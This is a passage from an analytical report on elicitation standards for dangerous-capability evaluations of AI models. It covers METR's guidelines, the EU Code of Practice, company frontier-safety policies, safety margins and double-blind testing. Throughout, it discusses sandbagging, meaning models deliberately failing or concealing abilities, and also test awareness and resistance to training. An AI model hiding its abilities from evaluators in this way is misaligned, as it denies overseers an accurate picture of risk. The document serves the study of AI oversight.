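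More detailed indices would not solve this, since a measured rate is only a lower bound on the rate achievable with the stated resources. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can act when a better method appears. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can test it again and restrict access, so a claim that states its date may be good enough as long as someone renews it. Once the weights are public, a new test can still reveal the higher rate, but nobody can restrict access to the model.

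## Elicitation standards in evaluation practice and in rules

Elicitation standards set the minimum methods, time and access that testers need before a low score can count in favour of safety. Requiring developers only to state how much effort they made doesn't require them to make more. A developer could truthfully report that a model scores 3% when a journalist tests it through a chat window, and never learn that it would score 40% if given worked examples.

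### How METR sorts failures

METR (2024) published one of the most detailed standards. Testers who follow it estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work on its prompts, tools and training, without doing all of that work themselves. They improve all three on a practice set of tasks, then run the result on a separate test set. At a minimum, they fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, let it reason step by step, and give it a command line and a way to manage long tasks. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the best.

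They then read every test run that fell short and decide why it did:

- **Spurious failures** have little to do with ability, and one small fix would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal on ethical grounds, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and a model that hands in its answer unchecked with most of its token budget unspent. Testers fix the problem and rerun the task, or simply count the run as a success.
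- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. For example, the model may misunderstand a tricky technical concept. Testers try to remedy such failures on the practice tasks, but let them stand on the test set.
- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps with some tasks and may do harm on others. A model that checks every step can run out of tokens, but one that hurries will make mistakes elsewhere. Testers can either patch these failures or work on them in practice and accept those that remain.

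Whether testers rerun a task after a spurious failure or count it as a success can change the score a lot. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, refuses or crashes on 25, and genuinely fails 35. Counting the 25 refusals and crashes as successes gives 65%. If the testers rerun those 25 tasks instead, and the model does as well on them as on the other 75, it will solve about 13 more and score 53%.

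Sorting failures into spurious and real does little against sandbagging. According to METR, an attentive person with no special expertise can spot and correct the spurious failures that come from a model's habits. But a model that deliberately gets a technical step wrong will look like one that misunderstood it, so testers will probably class the failure as real and leave it uncorrected. METR had not yet run a full evaluation with this method when it published the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

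The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* deals more with making results comparable. The institute's researchers choose a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against test material leaking into training, and share both the methods that worked and those that didn't. They also use elicitation to model attackers with different levels of prompting skill, subject knowledge and computing power, which amounts to choosing a reference tester for each threat.

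### Rules for developers

The European Union has written elicitation into its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code or by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it, began on 2 August 2026. The Code's part on severe risks applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

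The Code's text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, calls for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Testers must minimise the risk of missing abilities and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools customers are likely to use with it. A company that plans to sell the model inside an agent can't meet this standard by testing only the bare model.

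The Code does not require a company to bring in outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe" to one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and another is that the company knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk. A model with a hidden ability could meet both conditions. The benchmarks must meet the Code's standards for evaluation, so good elicitation may narrow this gap, but the company would do that elicitation without an outside check.

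Anthropic has moved away from tests fixed in advance. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model without stronger safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from set thresholds. The first version had committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still lists capability thresholds but says that Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed them. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but says that Anthropic can't commit unilaterally to all its recommendations for the industry. An argument is harder for a model or a developer to game than a known test, but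 it is also harder for outsiders to judge an argument than to check whether the company ran a test it had promised.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". It supplements the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still regards as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it did so in August, when several days of internal tests and expert assessments led it to conclude that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra.

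This reverses the default in a tester-relative definition. Good elicitation still matters because OpenAI also uses quick tests to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A low score can help do that only if a capable model would have scored higher.

The alert thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* give the company some time to react before a model reaches a critical level, but only if tests show the model's abilities growing.

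### What each requirement can bring out

In a protocol that accompanies the guidelines, METR (2024) recommends a computing budget of at least twice the cost of having a person do the task. If a task takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour, the budget is at least $1,600. That would pay for 160 attempts at $10 each, AISI's average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens. For a two-minute question at the same hourly rate, the minimum is less than $7. The rule therefore gives the largest budgets to long tasks, which a low limit cuts off first.

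The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, along with enough computing power for long runs and repeats. Extra time and money mainly help testers find unelicited abilities. If testers also train the model, they may bring out latent abilities too.

Under the Code, evaluation teams should get the version of a model with the fewest safety measures, such as a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. This addresses abilities that the developer withholds, but not abilities that a model hides for other reasons. Developers also have to be careful how they produce such a version. In the auditing game, training models to stop refusing restored none of the planted abilities.

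Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on correct solutions to the kind of task being tested, which is the most direct remedy for sandbagging in these standards. They allowed their testers up to sixteen solutions, to imitate cases where people can write only a few, and one was enough to restore the planted abilities. METR warns against training on solutions to the test tasks themselves, because the model could memorise them. Testers can follow both recommendations by training on some tasks of a given kind and testing on others.

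METR's minimum includes fine-tuning for general skills such as following instructions, and the Code lists fine-tuning only as an example of a suitable technique. A company could therefore train its model to use tools, never train it on hacking, and argue that it had met either standard. If the model held back only on hacking, that training might not stop it from doing so.

**Safety margins.** A safety margin is the distance that a developer keeps between a measured ability and the level it considers dangerous. METR's protocol shows how to calculate one. It sorts tasks into levels by the time they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the last. If L is the sum of the average success rates at all levels, then

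> horizon in hours = 4^L / 60

Suppose a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels and on none at higher levels. Then L is 3.34 and the horizon is about 1.7 hours. If the developer expects better scaffolds to raise the success rate at the fifth level to 60%, L rises to 3.84 and the horizon doubles to 3.4 hours. A developer with a danger threshold of three hours should therefore act as though the model had crossed it.

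It is harder to know how large a gain to expect. Under the Code, companies should consider possible under-elicitation, later improvements and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. If outsiders had repeatedly doubled a developer's published scores with its earlier models, a margin smaller than twofold would be hard to defend. In 2024 METR thought that a measured horizon below one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely, even if the developer scaled the model up fourfold. Claude Opus 4.6 has since reached about 12 hours on METR's later scale, so this assurance no longer covers the leading models.

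A margin based on ordinary elicitation gains gives little protection against sandbagging. A model that deliberately scores zero may have an expert's skill, but multiplying its score by two or four still gives zero.

To check an evaluation procedure, METR suggests running all of it on a reference model and seeing whether the score is about what people would expect. A low score would point to a bad scaffold or a bug. METR also suggests running it on a password-locked model, which researchers have trained to withhold an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure works, the lock should make no difference to the final score. This check measures whether testers can bring out a withheld ability, at least when researchers have trained the model to withhold it.

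A few successes are only weak evidence that testers rarely miss hidden abilities. Testers who miss 14% of such abilities would still have about a 5% chance of restoring the hidden ability in all of 20 test models. After 60 successes in a row, the highest plausible miss rate is about 5% by the same reasoning. If the probability that a new model has a dangerous ability is 30% before the test, failing to find the ability lowers it to about 6% with a miss rate of 14%, and to 2% with a miss rate of 5%. These figures apply only if abilities that nobody planted are as easy to bring out as those planted in the test models.

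In 2024, METR did not think a password-locked check needed to be a firm requirement. The Code lists work with specially trained test models among its examples of evaluation methods, but it does not require companies to measure how often their own testers miss an ability. Anthropic plans to test its auditing methods with adversarial exercises. For its most demanding threshold, it also plans to make its internal team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. That would be a useful check on Anthropic's testers because it compares them with other people attempting the same task.

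METR asks testers to explain each unsuccessful run and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team can later test the declaration by trying to get a much better score. Testers may exclude or rerun faulty attempts, but if doing so lowers the score significantly, METR treats it as a sign of gaming.

Companies that sign the Code have to tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and what access the testers had. They also have to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If an obvious elicitation failure affects 10% of the runs, five samples have only a 41% chance of including an affected run.

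On Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card, researchers justify the assumptions behind a score. Several systematic effects can shift the score:

> score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + … + random error

A reader who sees only the score can't separate these terms. If the researchers state that they used one wording, one setting for randomness and one system prompt, the reader at least knows which effects they could not have measured. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, combines reporting with pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before they see the results. This combination makes it harder for researchers to stop looking for better prompts as soon as a score is conveniently low.

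The table shows how each requirement bears on hidden abilities.

| Requirement | Unelicited | Latent | Withheld by the model | Withheld by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More effort and a larger budget | Good chance, if one of the added methods works | Only if the effort includes training | Only if a prompt or tool happens to defeat the concealment | Sometimes, through a jailbreak |
| Model without refusal training | Little help | Little help | Little help | Brings out most abilities that safeguards block |
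| Fine-tuning on the task itself | Usually brings it out | Brings it out if the examples are suitable | Best available method, unless the model resists training | Usually brings it out |
| Safety margin | Allows for a moderate gap | Allows for a moderate gap | Unreliable, because the gap may be of any size | Unreliable if safeguards block whole subjects |
| Check on reference models or planted abilities | Exposes poor scaffolds | Shows whether training works on known cases | Estimates the miss rate for similar concealment | Can test whether removing a safeguard restores the ability |
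| Report of methods tried | Shows which methods remain | Shows whether anyone trained the model | Shows whether anyone looked for concealment | Shows which safeguards were active |

Only the first three requirements bring out additional abilities. The others help people decide how much to trust a low score and how much caution to add to it. Fine-tuning covers the most columns, but neither METR's guidelines nor the Code clearly requires testers to fine-tune on the dangerous task itself.

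### What testers get in practice

Time can be a serious constraint. METR had ten days to test OpenAI's o1, which was apparently too little time to fix the model's spurious failures. Small changes to the scaffold were still producing substantial gains, and METR could not confidently place an upper bound on what the model could do. The Code's 20 business days would have given METR nearly three times as long.

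The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' practices with the Code. Its entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 credits Anthropic with using flexible token limits in hacking tests and reporting results for five attempts per task in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both practices add effort, so they mostly address unelicited abilities.

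Company reports from 2026, such as those on Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Mythos 5.2, also discuss concealment. Anthropic gives a rate of test awareness for Mythos 5.2, but to derive a miss rate from it, Anthropic would have to show how often awareness lowered a score and by how much.

Outside testers have often had worse access than the developer's own staff, as Sayash Kapoor's complaint about Claude Fable 5 illustrates. The Code requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

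Two companies have recently gone further for selected organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research organisation) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

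These arrangements change both who does the testing and what they can do. Outside testers working inside a company can learn which methods its staff have already tried and where the model did unexpectedly well. They also have less reason than the developer to be satisfied with a low score. With four organisations testing at OpenAI, one team's habits are less likely to decide the result. But an ability outside every agreed scope may still go untested, and six people can't repeat all the work of a large laboratory.

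#### Double-blind evaluation

Google DeepMind's pilot of August 2026 let outside evaluators keep their questions secret but did not give them closer access to the model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that normally either the evaluator has to show its questions to the company or the company has to hand over its model's weights. In the pilot, both the questions and the weights went into a sealed computing environment on Google's cloud, with cryptographic checks that neither side could see the other's material.

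According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluator AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute put unreleased questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that was no longer new. Google could see neither the questions nor the answers. OpenMined, which develops PySyft, had tried the software with Anthropic and the UK's AISI in 2024, but only with a public model and public data.

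Google's main aim in keeping the questions secret is to prevent inflated scores from models that have already seen them. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail particular questions. However, the model still reads the questions and may recognise what they are for, and evaluators gain no new way to bring out an ability. Software of this kind could in principle also let outsiders fine-tune a model or study its internal activity without taking the weights away, which would do more to reveal hidden abilities than secret questions do.

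### Objections to demanding more from testers

#### Cost

METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. Much of the work is reading failed runs, and METR acknowledges that finding and correcting failures during the test may take a lot of labour. A company that releases a new version every few weeks can't easily do this each time.

The cost is still small compared with that of training a leading model, which is METR's comparison. Companies can also reserve the full procedure for the cases that need it. The Code allows lighter tests during development, as long as companies do a full assessment before release and test more thoroughly if the light tests or incidents give them reason to. A developer who spends less on elicitation can compensate with a wider safety margin. For sandbagging, the cheapest useful step may be to write a few good solutions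 and train the model on them. Dropping that step to save money would be a mistake, since more prompting is a poor substitute.

#### Creating the ability under test

Testers who train a model to design weapons or break into computers may make it more dangerous, and they may report an ability that the original model didn't have. Testers who follow METR's guidelines can inflate a result even without training the model, if they wrongly class real failures as spurious.

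If misusers could do the same training, it matters little to the risk whether the model already had the ability. If only the developer could do it, testers can't attribute the result to the original model without a comparison to a model that lacked the ability. Either way, testers should guard the trained copy as closely as its new abilities require. The Code tells companies to consider the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access and to protect unreleased weights.

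Substitute tasks reduce the danger but also make the test less sensitive. Testers could train a model on harmless programming problems and then measure its hacking ability. In the auditing game, however, training on other tests barely changed Oak's hacking score. For the most dangerous subjects, a few demonstrations in a secure environment may be a better compromise than a large, harmless training set.

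#### False alarms

If developers act whenever they can't rule out an ability, they will sometimes restrict a harmless model, and wider margins make this more common. With a threshold of eight hours and a fourfold margin, every model with a measured horizon above two hours would trigger precautions, including models that no later method would bring near eight hours. Security researchers and biologists would lose useful help for no good reason.

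METR recommends that a first alarm usually lead to a pause and better tests, and only then to expensive precautions. It also recommends repeated runs when the result is too uncertain to show that a model is below a threshold. The developer can either keep testing until the confidence interval lies below the threshold, correcting statistically for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold.

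A company that has just crossed its own threshold has a strong incentive to design new tests that the model will fail, so METR wants independent experts to examine any new tests. Under its guidelines, testers who see a suspicious success should alter and rerun the task only if there is a clear bug, or if people who repeat the task find it much easier than before. Without this limit, a company could dismiss every unwelcome success as an error.

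False accusations of sandbagging matter less because a developer can act on the score a model reaches after training without determining why its earlier score was low.

#### The best available tester sets the ceiling

A state-of-the-art standard is still relative to testers. A claim that no known method would have brought out an ability is better evidence than one team's failure to do so, but it doesn't cover methods that nobody has discovered. METR's declaration is open about this limit. It requires testers to say only that they know of no approach that would predictably produce a large gain, not to rule out that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that works.

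For misuse, that is a reasonable standard as long as testers remain better than misusers at eliciting a model's abilities. Comparing forecasts with later results, as METR suggests, would show whether they do. If other teams regularly exceeded the adjusted scores, the margins would have to grow. The monitoring that the Code requires after release, for instance through bug bounties and user reports, can provide some of the evidence.

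This reply doesn't work for an ability a model would use only for its own purposes, because there is no misuser whose skill the testers must at least match. Anthropic's policy allows a developer to rely heavily on tests of what a model can't do as long as sabotage by the model is barely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case for safety to also draw on measures such as code review, monitoring, and limits on what any one AI system can access inside the company. These measures can reduce harm even if the model has an ability its testers missed.
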